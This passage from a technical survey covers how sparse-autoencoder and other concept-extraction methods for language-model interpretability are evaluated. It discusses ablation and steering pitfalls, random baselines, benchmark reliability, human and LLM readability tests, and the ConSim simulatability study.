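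Adding 0.1 of each concept gives the same ranking, since the logit rises by 0.01 for the first and 0.1 for the second. But small additions can be a poor guide to how much removal would change the probability. At a probability of 0.987, the logistic curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.987 × 0.013 ≈ 0.013. If the slope stayed constant, removing the second concept would lower the probability by about 4 × 0.013 ≈ 0.05, but it actually lowers it by 0.41.

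The output measure therefore matters as well as the edit. Li and colleagues combine the two edits with changes in loss, in KL divergence, and in the logit of the predicted or correct class. They later check how closely the resulting measures correlate.

### When ablation misleads

Ablation can produce an activation that the model never computes. In the example, h = (3, 4). Let the concept be v = (1, 1). Then v·h = 7 and v·v = 2, so ablation gives (3, 4) − 3.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5). If the layer ends in a ReLU, no text could produce the −0.5. The model's response to such an activation may have little to do with how it handles real texts.

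Kumar and Ahuja add that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and may disturb other concepts. A common alternative is to replace the concept's value with its average across texts, but Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable enough to avoid entirely. Such tests are hard to avoid for the middle layers of a language model, where SURF does not apply because the path from concepts to output is not linear.

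Ablation can also miss concepts that the model uses. Suppose two concepts each contribute 4 to a logit of 8. Removing either one lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.982, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. Testing the concepts one at a time would make both look unimportant.

The edit may also be too small to change the model's output. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes removing three SAE concepts related to answer format from Gemma 3 4B. The ablation removed about 0.4% of the activation's length on average, too little to change the model's most likely next token. A null result from such a small edit is weak evidence that the model ignores answer format. Researchers can help prevent such results from being misread by reporting the size of each edit along with its effect.

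### A probe's score is not an effect on the output

Many researchers choose concepts whose activations rise and fall with some behaviour, without intervening on the model. For example, they might train a linear probe to predict the model's output from a concept's activation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared scores from such methods with the effects of interventions, using SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capital cities and simple arithmetic.

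In the simplest case, h = (x, x) contains two numbers that are always equal, and the model outputs the second. A probe that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly. It implies that raising the first number by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is zero. In text, a "hospital" concept could similarly get credit for the effects of a "surgery" concept that usually accompanies it.

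For the concepts that one discovery method selected, the true effect per unit was typically 2.8% to 4.6% of what the probe implied, depending on the model. Correlated activations were one cause. Another was that the model's response was curved, so its slope at a given text differed from the overall trend across texts.

Guo and colleagues got much better predictions from the gradient, which takes one backward pass through the model for each prompt. They estimate the effect of an edit Δ(h) on an output F as

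effect ≈ average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

where ∇F(h) is the gradient. When they ablated single concepts, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases with any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for a concept that was active only earlier in the text.

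In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the concept that the discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the concept ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They chose the example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

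The gradient predicted the effect of adding a concept well at strengths up to the highest seen in the data, but at five times that strength most predictions were off by more than half. An analyst can use gradients to find a few promising concepts among thousands, then carry out the actual edit on those.

Guo and colleagues also prove that observations alone cannot, in general, determine the effect of an edit. If the edit moves the activation in a direction that never varies across the observed texts, two models can agree on all of those texts and still respond differently to the edit. In their data, nearly all of a typical edit lay in such directions. This is partly because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, and the activations for 11 prompts can vary along at most ten directions. A larger sample would cover more directions, but someone with access to the model can avoid the problem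 by making the edit and measuring its effect.

### Comparing a concept with random directions

A large effect may have nothing to do with the concept, since moving an activation far enough in almost any direction disrupts a model. Researchers can control for this by repeating the intervention with edits of the same size in random directions.

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this control can change the conclusion. Lee and colleagues trained three language models on invented clinical notes containing names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses. They tried to suppress each kind of information by editing one SAE concept at each of three layers, giving 36 cases. In 17 of them, the private text became clearly less probable, which is the usual criterion for success. Lee and colleagues also required the private tokens to fall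 in the model's ranking of candidates, and both effects to be at least five times as large as those of random directions. Only one case met these requirements, and three did when the factor was two instead of five.

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the random directions reduced the private text's probability more than the selected concept did, for all four kinds of information. The edit succeeded only for names at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the selected concept's effect was about 2,000 times that of the random directions. That edit changed accuracy on medical and general-knowledge tests by at most one percentage point, while two of the failed edits lowered it by between 12 and 34 points. The failed edits seem to have reduced the private text's probability by damaging the model generally.

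Comparing a concept with others from the same SAE is a harder and more informative test than comparing it with completely random directions, because the model may be barely sensitive to a completely random direction. For names at layer 8 of Llama, the selected concept had a larger effect than completely random directions. But when Lee and colleagues drew 20 other concepts from the same SAE, 14 had a larger effect than the selected one.

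Strengthening some concepts clearly changes the model's output. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), researchers combined ten SAE concepts that respond to informal language across several languages. As they increased the strength of the combined direction, the model's English text became steadily less formal. The correlation between strength and formality was −0.79, compared with an average of 0.006 for random sets of ten concepts.

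If changing a concept's direction has a larger effect than changing random directions, the direction matters, but this doesn't show that its label describes the effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a case where strongly suppressing selected concepts damaged the model's answers to unrelated control prompts. The diversity of its output fell to about 30% of normal, compared with 90% for random directions of the same size. Suppressing the concepts caused a general loss of coherence, which testing on unrelated prompts helps distinguish from an effect specific to the concept.

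### Random baselines for whole dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, extended random controls from single concepts to whole SAEs. They began with artificial activations of 100 numbers each, built from 3,200 known concepts with about 20 active at a time. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true concepts and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost only the most common concepts.

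Real models provide no such answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part stayed random:

- **Frozen decoder:** the concept directions never change from their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which texts activate each concept stay random, and training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

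If the standard tests detect learned concepts, ordinary SAEs should score much higher than these. In the main comparison, on Gemma-2-2B, the differences were small.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known category with one concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

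The last test, RAVEL, is an intervention. For example, it might transfer concept values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan, then check that the model still gives French as the language of Paris. A random baseline succeeds on this test, so even good results from an intervention do not prove that an SAE has found the model's own units.

The soft-frozen version came closest on reconstruction, interpretability and editing, but its directions are not completely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a learned component of length 0.6. With fully frozen directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the RAVEL score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training the directions contributes something. However, under Paulo and Belrose's similarity threshold of 0.7, every soft-frozen direction still counts as the random direction it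 started from.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general. They suggest that an ordinary dictionary with tens of thousands of directions will contain some that match a given category by chance. A score is therefore more informative when compared with the score of a random baseline of the same size.

### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

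Most researchers use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, to compare SAEs. Chanin (2026) checked how repeatable the tests are in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by scoring one SAE five times with different random seeds. He used the spread of those scores to calculate the smallest difference between two single-run scores that is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
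|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five concepts | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on five datasets, one concept | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten concepts | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 concepts | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests use ablation, which means removing concepts. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then remove the concepts most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they remove the concepts most important to one category and check whether probes for other categories still work.

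Chanin recommends against using either spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation. On artificial data with known concepts, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary on spurious correlation removal. When that test removed 500 concepts, better SAEs tended to score lower (the rank correlation between score and true quality was −0.64). Targeted probe perturbation scores had essentially no correlation with true quality at the standard setting of ten concepts. With 50 or more concepts, scores fell as the SAEs were trained for longer.

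Even the sounder tests often fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin compared four variants of one design, training each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of these measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL's disentanglement score and two versions of the probing test with 113 datasets. On several of the remaining metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed.

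The 0.03 gap between ordinary SAEs and random baselines in finding a category with one concept is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin estimates is needed for a reliable difference on that type of test, at least for the SAE he measured. But RAVEL is one of the most repeatable tests in the collection, and a partly random dictionary did as well on it as an ordinary SAE.

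## Testing whether people can read the concepts

A readability test shows people the words or passages that activate a concept and measures how easily they can tell what the examples have in common. Many of these tests come from research on topic models, which sort documents into topics and describe each topic with a list of words. Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic substitutes, but these are only useful if they agree with people's judgements.

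### Ratings, names and intruders

In the simplest test, readers rate how well a concept's top words belong together, often on a scale from 1 to 3 or 1 to 5. Ratings are quick to collect, but a reader can give a high rating without being able to name the concept. Asking readers for a name avoids this problem. If several people independently write "surgery", the concept is probably clear, although someone still has to decide whether "surgery" and "operations" count as the same name.

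Each question in an intruder test has a right answer. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes the original version for topic models, in which readers see a topic's top words and one word from a different topic, and try to find the odd one out. This should be easy only if the other words form a recognisable group. A question from *Word Equations* (2020) lists beetle, insect, devote, bee and ants. Most people would choose "devote", while someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

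The difficulty depends on the intruder. "Devote", for example, stands out partly because it is a verb. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) used intruders about as common as the topic's own words, so that readers could not find them by looking for the rarest word.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the test to SAEs by using short passages instead of words. Four passages activate the concept and have their active tokens highlighted, while a fifth does not activate it and has random tokens highlighted. The four active passages all come from the same tenth of the concept's activation range, so the test also covers weak activations.

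The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 concepts from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% when the activations were strongest. They scored above 80% on a third of the concepts and below 30% on one in seven. Other readers may do worse, since both researchers work on SAEs.

In another version of the test, all five passages activate the concept, but one activates it much more weakly than the others. The weak passage would be hard to pick out if the concept meant the same thing at every strength, but Llama 3.1 70B found it in up to 51% of cases. Some concepts therefore look different when they are weakly active, and a single label may not cover both weak and strong activations.

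### Scoring readability without readers

Topic coherence measures estimate from word statistics whether a list of words belongs together. One of them, UCI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

UCI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

If "scalpel" occurs in 1% of texts, "surgeon" in 2% and both in 0.5%, the score is log(0.005 / 0.0002) = log 25 ≈ 3.2. Two unrelated words would score about 0.

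Automatic coherence measures are only a rough guide to what people find readable. Prouteau and colleagues gave philosophy students the intruder test on topics from philosophy of science journals, and the results did not always agree with a coherence measure. *ProxAnn* (2025) cites earlier evidence that automatic coherence measures exaggerate the differences that people see between topics.

*Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence ratings missed subtleties in how people interpreted topics, although the model is now several generations old. For SAE concepts, the most common substitute for testing with people is the LLM score described earlier, in which one LLM describes a concept and another uses the description to predict the concept's activations.

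### One definition for neurons, SAEs and TCAV

Li and colleagues asked which of these measures can be trusted, and whether readable concepts are also the faithful ones. Their definition of a concept as a virtual neuron, a function a(h) of the activation h, let them compare concepts from different methods, which differ only in the function:

| Method | Function |
|---|---|
| Individual neuron | a(h) = the neuron's own value, hᵢ |
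| SAE | a(h) = ReLU(v·h + b) |
| TCAV | a(h) = v·h + b |

Here v is the concept's direction and b is an offset. With this definition, a researcher can find the tokens that activate any concept and edit the activation to change the concept's value, without knowing which method produced the concept.

Their main readability measure, which they call EmbCos, has three steps:

1. Run a large collection of texts through the model and find the tokens on which the concept is most active.
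2. Remove the surrounding words one at a time to find those that most affect the concept's activation on these tokens.
3. Keep the top ten tokens from these steps and compare their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them.

The similarity of two tokens x and y is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

EmbCos(x, y) = e(x)·e(y) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(y)‖)

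A concept scores well if its tokens have similar embeddings. Li and colleagues also applied the measure to outputs, using the tokens the model is most likely to produce when only that concept is highly active.

Embeddings can capture the similarity between related words that rarely occur together. One SAE concept responded to "north", "west", "east" and similar words. It ranked first of 200 concepts for readability by EmbCos but 172nd by UCI, because a text that mentions one compass direction often doesn't mention the others. However, the embeddings come from the model under study, so EmbCos measures whether the model represents the tokens similarly. Li and colleagues used human raters to test whether people also see them as similar.

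### Which measures were reliable

The main experiment used the third of six layers in Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters. Li and colleagues drew 100 concepts at random from the layer's neurons and 100 from an SAE, and computed the automatic measures on about 328,000 tokens of text. Three raters from the team's academic institution scored all 200 concepts from 1 to 5, once for the input tokens and once for the output tokens. They had up to five minutes per concept and did not know whether it came from the neurons or the SAE.

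To measure how well the raters agreed, Li and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of concepts and asks whether two sets of scores put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average between raters was 0.77 for inputs and 0.75 for outputs. Ignoring ties, this means two raters ordered about seven in eight pairs of concepts the same way.

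Li and colleagues required the automatic measures to have a correlation of at least 0.9 between two runs on the same concepts. The LLM score did not reach this threshold. EmbCos did, as expected, because it involves no randomness and gives the same result for the same texts. A more demanding test checked whether scores stayed consistent across different subsets of the texts. EmbCos also passed this test, but UCI and a related word-count measure failed.

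EmbCos also matched the human ratings about as well as the LLM score did. On input tokens, its tau with the ratings was 0.56, compared with 0.54 for the LLM score. EmbCos had a slightly higher Spearman correlation (0.70 against 0.67), and the LLM score had a slightly higher Pearson correlation (0.70 against 0.68). EmbCos is far cheaper than the LLM score, which cost about $1 per concept.

On output tokens, EmbCos had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the ratings, compared with 0.12 for the LLM score. The LLM score's low correlation is expected, because the LLM was given only what activates a concept. The input and output versions of the readability measures correlated below 0.15 with each other, so a concept with clear triggers may have effects that are hard to understand.

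### Are readable concepts also faithful?

Li and colleagues measured faithfulness with the interventions from the previous section, removing a concept or adding a little of it and recording how the output changed. The correlations of these scores with the automatic readability scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.3. Results were similar in two other layers of Pythia-70M and in one layer of GPT-2.

A small example shows how weak such a correlation is. Suppose five concepts have these ranks, where 1 is best:

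| Concept | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Faithfulness rank | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Of the ten pairs, six are in the same order on both standards (A–B, A–D, A–E, B–D, C–D and C–E) and four are in the opposite order (A–C, B–C, B–E and D–E), so tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. The most readable concept ranks second on faithfulness, behind one that ranks third on readability.

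If there are no ties, a tau between 0.0 and 0.3 means that the more readable of two concepts is also the more faithful one 50% to 65% of the time. Readability is therefore a poor way to find faithful concepts, but choosing readable concepts does not mean giving up faithfulness, because a trade-off would make tau clearly negative.

If the two standards were independent, about one concept in 16, or 12 or 13 of the 200, would be in the top quarter on both. Someone who needs only a few good concepts could then find them by measuring concepts on both standards. If there were a strong trade-off between the standards, there might be almost no concepts that did well on both.

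The size of the correlation is less certain. The faithfulness measures had an average correlation of only about 0.5 with each other, so each probably captures only part of faithfulness, and the true correlation with readability could be stronger than 0.3. But some of the positive correlation may come from pooling the SAE's concepts with neurons. The SAE's concepts scored higher on average for both faithfulness and readability, which would produce a positive correlation even if the two were unrelated within each method.

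### SAEs against neurons and a supervised concept

SAEs did better than neurons on every measure, which shows that a better extraction method can improve results on both standards at once. TCAV, the supervised method, did better still. Li and colleagues trained it to separate harmful questions from random text, and the resulting concept responded to tokens such as "fraudulent", "violence" and "stealing" and promoted "illegal" and "prosecution".

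TCAV's lead is hard to interpret because it rests on this one concept. Li and colleagues chose it for its clear theme and compared it with the average of 100 random SAE concepts, which varied widely. One of the better SAE concepts responded to compass directions, and one from the bottom tenth responded to "carbohydrates", "radiation", "musician" and "caution". A fairer comparison would use many supervised concepts, or compare TCAV's concept with the SAE concept that most closely matches harmful questions.

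The human ratings also separated the methods less clearly than the automatic measures did, because raters mostly gave scores from 2 to 4. Coherence is only a proxy for understanding, since a reader may recognise a list of compass directions without knowing what the model does with them. Pythia-70M is far smaller than the models people use in practice, and Li and colleagues call for tests on larger ones.

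### Do newer LLM judges agree with people?

LLMs have improved greatly since the study by Li and colleagues, and in several recent comparisons they judged concepts much as people do. In the intruder test, the scores of Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, correlated with the human scores at 0.84. Paulo and Belrose also found that people usually scored higher than the LLM, so the LLM was not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. A score that takes less computation, based on the similarity of whole passages, reached a correlation of only 0.48.

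Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether a description predicts when an SAE concept is active. Its answers matched people's in 97.3% of cases, but the correlation was only 0.74. Match rates can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If a concept is inactive on 90 of 100 texts, two judges who always answer "inactive" will agree on all 100, even if they don't read them.

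Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement. *RouterInterp* (2026) studied models that route each token to specialised parts of the network. In a small comparison, it found that its LLM judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, by both match rate and kappa. How well people agree depends on the question. The two researchers who checked SAE descriptions for Liu and colleagues had a kappa of 0.83 on whether a description was plausible, but only 0.58 on how a concept's triggers related to its effects.

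However, LLM judges may be too quick to name a concept. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o examined 25 concepts from a standard SAE on the same layer of Pythia-70M that Li and colleagues had studied. They named all 25, although they could have answered "no clear concept". The SAE was different from the one Li and colleagues used, so its concepts may have been clearer, but we can't tell without human raters.

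### Why LLM scores still vary

A judge can agree with people about a particular set of examples and still give a concept very different scores when the examples change. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this by scoring about 250 concepts from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They report the intraclass correlation:

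ICC = variance between concepts / (variance between concepts + variance within concepts)

A value of 1 means that each concept always gets the same score. A value near 0 means that a concept's score varies about as much between runs as scores vary between randomly chosen concepts. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues regard anything under 0.5 as poor. The table gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

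| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| LLM that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores barely change when a description is reworded, which suggests that the LLM responds to the description's meaning. But choosing different examples from the same collection of texts changes how the concepts rank. For both tests, the ten best concepts from one choice of examples overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random sets would. Low agreement between different text sources is less concerning, since a concept for programming code may deserve a low score on Wikipedia, but the rankings were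 also unstable between two general collections of web text.

Average scores for whole SAEs were much steadier and differed little between types of SAE. Human raters may not see much difference either. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), neither people's ratings nor LLM scores clearly separated three types of SAE. The averages may therefore be adequate for describing a whole dictionary, but picking out its most readable concepts requires scoring each one on several sets of examples.

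Some tests can also give high scores for the wrong reason. Neuronpedia, the public website for SAE concepts, stores fuzzing tests in which an LLM decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit a description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined these tests for 500 GPT-2 concepts and found that 91.3% of the active passages had the most active token exactly in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the LLMs and 0.5 for guessing.

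Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the website's code. The rule's score fell to 0.880 when the inactive passages had random marks. Chen found little sign that the LLMs were using the shortcut, but only 16 test items per LLM could have revealed it. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can reach without the description, and testing with descriptions shuffled between concepts. The descriptions clearly mattered in a test on passages cut at random places, where one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it read the right descriptions and 0.013 when it read shuffled ones.

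### Concepts that are readable one at a time

All these tests evaluate one concept at a time, but a reader usually sees several together. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that ordinary SAE training doesn't limit how similar two concepts can be, so each may be interpretable while the difference between them is unclear. Two concepts that both look like "surgery" would each pass the intruder test, but a reader wouldn't know how they differ.

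Prouteau and colleagues designed a test for this problem in topic models. Readers see eight words, four of them in bold, and decide whether they come from one topic or two. In the mixed sets, the bold words are the top four from one topic and the others are the top four from a very similar topic. If readers can't tell mixed sets from single topics, the topics are not distinct enough. The results broadly agreed with a simple automatic measure, the share of words in the topics' top lists that are not repeats. The same test would work for the top words of SAE concepts.

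For whole SAE dictionaries, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose five requirements:

- Each SAE concept stands for one idea.
- No two SAE concepts stand for the same idea.
- Together they cover all the ideas that matter.
- None is permanently inactive.
- Only a few are active on any one input.

One study tested more than 600 SAEs and paid particular attention to dominant concepts, which account for a large share of the total activation on a typical input. An ordinary average gives every concept equal weight, so it can hide problems in the concepts readers will see most often. For each concept, an LLM read a description and ranked three texts by how strongly they should activate the concept. Guessing would produce the right order one time in six.

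The LLM ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of concepts and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The average difference was small, and for two of the seven types of SAE, including JumpReLU, the LLM was not significantly less accurate on dominant concepts. The difference was larger for BatchTopK, where the LLM was correct 61.5% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% of the time for the least dominant. In the median SAE, dominant concepts also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (concepts whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7) as the average active concept.

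Zhang and Wang's main results show that readability is slightly worse for dominant concepts, meaning the most active ones. They describe these as the concepts that contribute most to the model's computation, which would suggest a mild conflict between readability and faithfulness. But a highly active concept may have little effect on the output, so the results leave open whether readability is worse for the concepts that the model relies on.

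Zhang and Wang directly tested the effects of one pair of concepts in Pythia-160M. One was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but they were active together on only seven, so someone who read only the passages that activate them would reasonably give them different names. Yet adding each concept's direction to the model's activations on the same set of prompts changed the output in almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.943 between the two effects.

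## Testing whether the concepts help a reader predict the model

Testing whether concepts help people predict a model's output is expensive because each method needs its own participants. Someone who has studied one explanation of a classifier already knows too much about it to test another. In ConSim, Poché and colleagues replaced the people with LLMs and scored each explanation as a whole, including the concepts, their labels and their importance scores. A method could therefore fail because of any of the three.

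### How ConSim works

An LLM acts as the reader and goes through three phases:

1. **Introduction.** The reader learns what the task is and which classes exist. It may also receive a global explanation, which lists the most important concepts for each class.
2. **Learning.** The reader sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions. Each text may come with a local explanation, which lists the concepts that contributed to that prediction.
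3. **Evaluation.** The reader predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. These come without local explanations, because the concepts behind a prediction would often give it away.

The simulatability score is the share of the new texts on which the reader and the classifier agree. Of the 40 texts in each test, the classifier gets 20 right and 20 wrong. A reader who always gives the correct answer will therefore agree with the classifier about half the time. To score higher, a reader has to match some of the classifier's mistakes.

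Poché and colleagues calculate a concept's importance by multiplying its code (the amount of the concept in the text) by the gradient of the class score with respect to that code. If a biography contains 2 units of a concept and each unit raises the score for "surgeon" by 1.5, the importance is 3. For a global explanation, they average the importance over the texts that the classifier assigns to a class, then divide by the total absolute importance of all the concepts. They convert the result to a symbol because LLMs are poor at comparing numbers. If four concepts have importances of 6, 2.5, −1.2 and 0.3, dividing by the total gives 0.6, 0.25, −0.12 and 0.03. The reader sees "++", "+" and "−" for the first three and no symbol for the fourth, which is below the cut-off of 0.05.

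One sample prompt uses 20 NMF concepts to explain a classifier that assigns short biographies to ten occupations. One concept that counts towards "dentist" has the top words dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth and teeth, which any reader could have guessed. Another that counts towards "dentist" has patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar and india. Few readers would guess that the classifier treats Indian names and places as evidence that someone is a dentist, so this concept could help them predict some of its mistakes, and an auditor would want to know about it.

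### Comparing methods across thousands of settings

The experiments used four datasets: the biographies, film reviews from IMDB, film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and tweets sorted by emotion. The classifiers were DistilBERT, T5 (an older Google model), Llama-3-8B, and versions of the first two that Poché and colleagues had modified to have no negative activations. They also varied the extraction method, the labels, the number of concepts, the choice of texts and the parts of the explanation that the reader saw. The number of settings is given as 24,560 in the main text but 23,360 in the appendix. Running them with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, cost about $7.

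Scores from different settings are not comparable, since guessing one of ten occupations is harder than guessing whether a review is positive. Poché and colleagues therefore compared two methods only in settings that were otherwise identical. A method gets 2 points for scoring higher than the other, 1 for a tie and 0 for scoring lower, and its win rate is its share of the available points. A method with two wins and a tie in three settings has a win rate of (2 + 2 + 1)/6, or 83%.

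A method's rank depends on how many other methods it beats or ties, with a win rate of at least 50% against each. This procedure, called Copeland's method, comes from voting theory. It ignores the margin of victory, so a win rate of 51% counts as much as one of 90%.

The table gives the overall ranking with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, along with the margins. "Raw activations" means treating each neuron as a concept.

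| Method | Rank | NMF's win rate against it | Average score compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | – | +7.6 points |
| SAE | 2 (tied) | 58% | +3.9 |
| ICA | 2 (tied) | 60% | +3.5 |
| Raw activations | 4 | 53% | +2.1 |
| No explanation | 5 | 65% | – |
| PCA | 6 | 66% | −1.8 |
| SVD | 7 | 68% | −2.8 |

Individual results are noisy because one extra correct prediction out of 20 raises a score by 5 points. NMF's advantage over no explanation had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across settings. Because there were so many settings, most average differences between methods were still statistically significant. PCA and SVD did slightly worse than no explanation, so their concepts may have misled the reader.

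Poché and colleagues repeated a smaller set of experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. NMF again ranked first with both models, and PCA and SVD again ranked below raw activations, the SAE and ICA.

### How much of the credit belongs to NMF

NMF beat raw activations by an average of 1.0 point, its smallest winning margin. NMF cannot handle negative activations, so Poché and colleagues tested it only on versions of DistilBERT and T5 that they had fine-tuned with an added ReLU. Raw activations ranked first on one of these modified classifiers and second on the other. On the unmodified versions, they ranked fourth, below giving readers no explanation. Much of NMF's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from the change to the classifiers, which made even single neurons informative.

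NMF is rarely an option for an existing classifier. The SAE and ICA were the top two methods on the three unmodified models. Poché and colleagues consider ICA the simplest to apply, because SAEs are fragile and hard to implement.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a replication led by the same first author, supports this advice. It used one existing, unmodified classifier for each of six datasets, and replaced NMF with Semi-NMF, which keeps the codes non-negative but allows negative numbers in the activations and the dictionary. With Qwen-3.5-9B, a small 2026 model from Alibaba, as the reader, the SAE ranked first, Semi-NMF and ICA took the next two places, and PCA and SVD stayed near the bottom. Non-negative codes alone were apparently not enough to put a method first.

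### Word lists against other labels

ConSim also compared two kinds of label. The simpler one lists the five words that activate a concept most and, if the concept can take negative values, the five that activate it least. The other uses a concept bank, a set of concepts with example sentences proposed by OpenAI's o1 model. Each extracted concept gets the name of the proposed concept whose sentences activate it most on average.

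Word lists ranked above concept-bank labels on all four datasets, and on the IMDB reviews the labels ranked below having no explanation at all. One likely reason is that a bank contains only ideas that its author thought of. An LLM asked for concepts relevant to occupations might propose "dental care" but probably not "Indian names and places".

The choice of labels also affected how the extraction methods ranked. With word lists, NMF alone ranked first, but with concept-bank labels it tied with the SAE and raw activations. Poor labels can hide differences between sets of concepts, so a ranking of extraction methods applies only to the labels used in the test.

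When Poché and colleagues compared word lists with LLM-written descriptions in the 2026 replication, word lists gave significantly higher scores in five of the six kinds of prompt that contained concepts, and the sixth showed no significant difference. They had expected the descriptions to work better, at a higher cost. A word list may keep details that a short description leaves out. But the reader was an LLM, and a person may find a sentence easier to use than a list such as "medicine/transfusion-free, hospital/clinic, medical-surgical".

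### Faithful concepts helped more, but reconstruction was not enough

Poché and colleagues tested whether concepts become less useful as they become more faithful, meaning that they preserve more of the model's behaviour. They correlated the methods' simulatability rankings with their rankings on 11 other measures, seven of which are in the table. For the first four, a positive number means that more faithful methods tended to help the reader more.

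| Measure | Rank correlation with simulatability |
|---|---|
| Preserving the output probabilities (KL divergence) | 0.46 |
| Preserving the class scores (squared error) | 0.42 |
| Preserving the activations (squared error) | 0.39 |
| Completeness | 0.28 |
| Total number of concepts | −0.08 |
| Number of active concepts per text | −0.38 |
| Share of concepts active per text | −0.62 |

The positive correlations contradict a simple trade-off between the two standards. They fit the weak positive correlations that Li and colleagues found between readability and faithfulness, although that study compared individual concepts and ConSim compares whole methods. Readers did better when a smaller share of the concepts was active. The total number of concepts hardly mattered, which makes sense because ConSim shows only the important ones, however large the dictionary is.

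PCA and SVD ranked last, which shows that good reconstruction does not make concepts useful. SVD reconstructs the activations with the lowest total squared error possible for any dictionary with the same number of directions, and PCA does too once the average activation is subtracted. Poché and colleagues state that SVD scores higher than NMF on several existing measures, but they publish no scores for individual methods, so we can't see how large the gap is.

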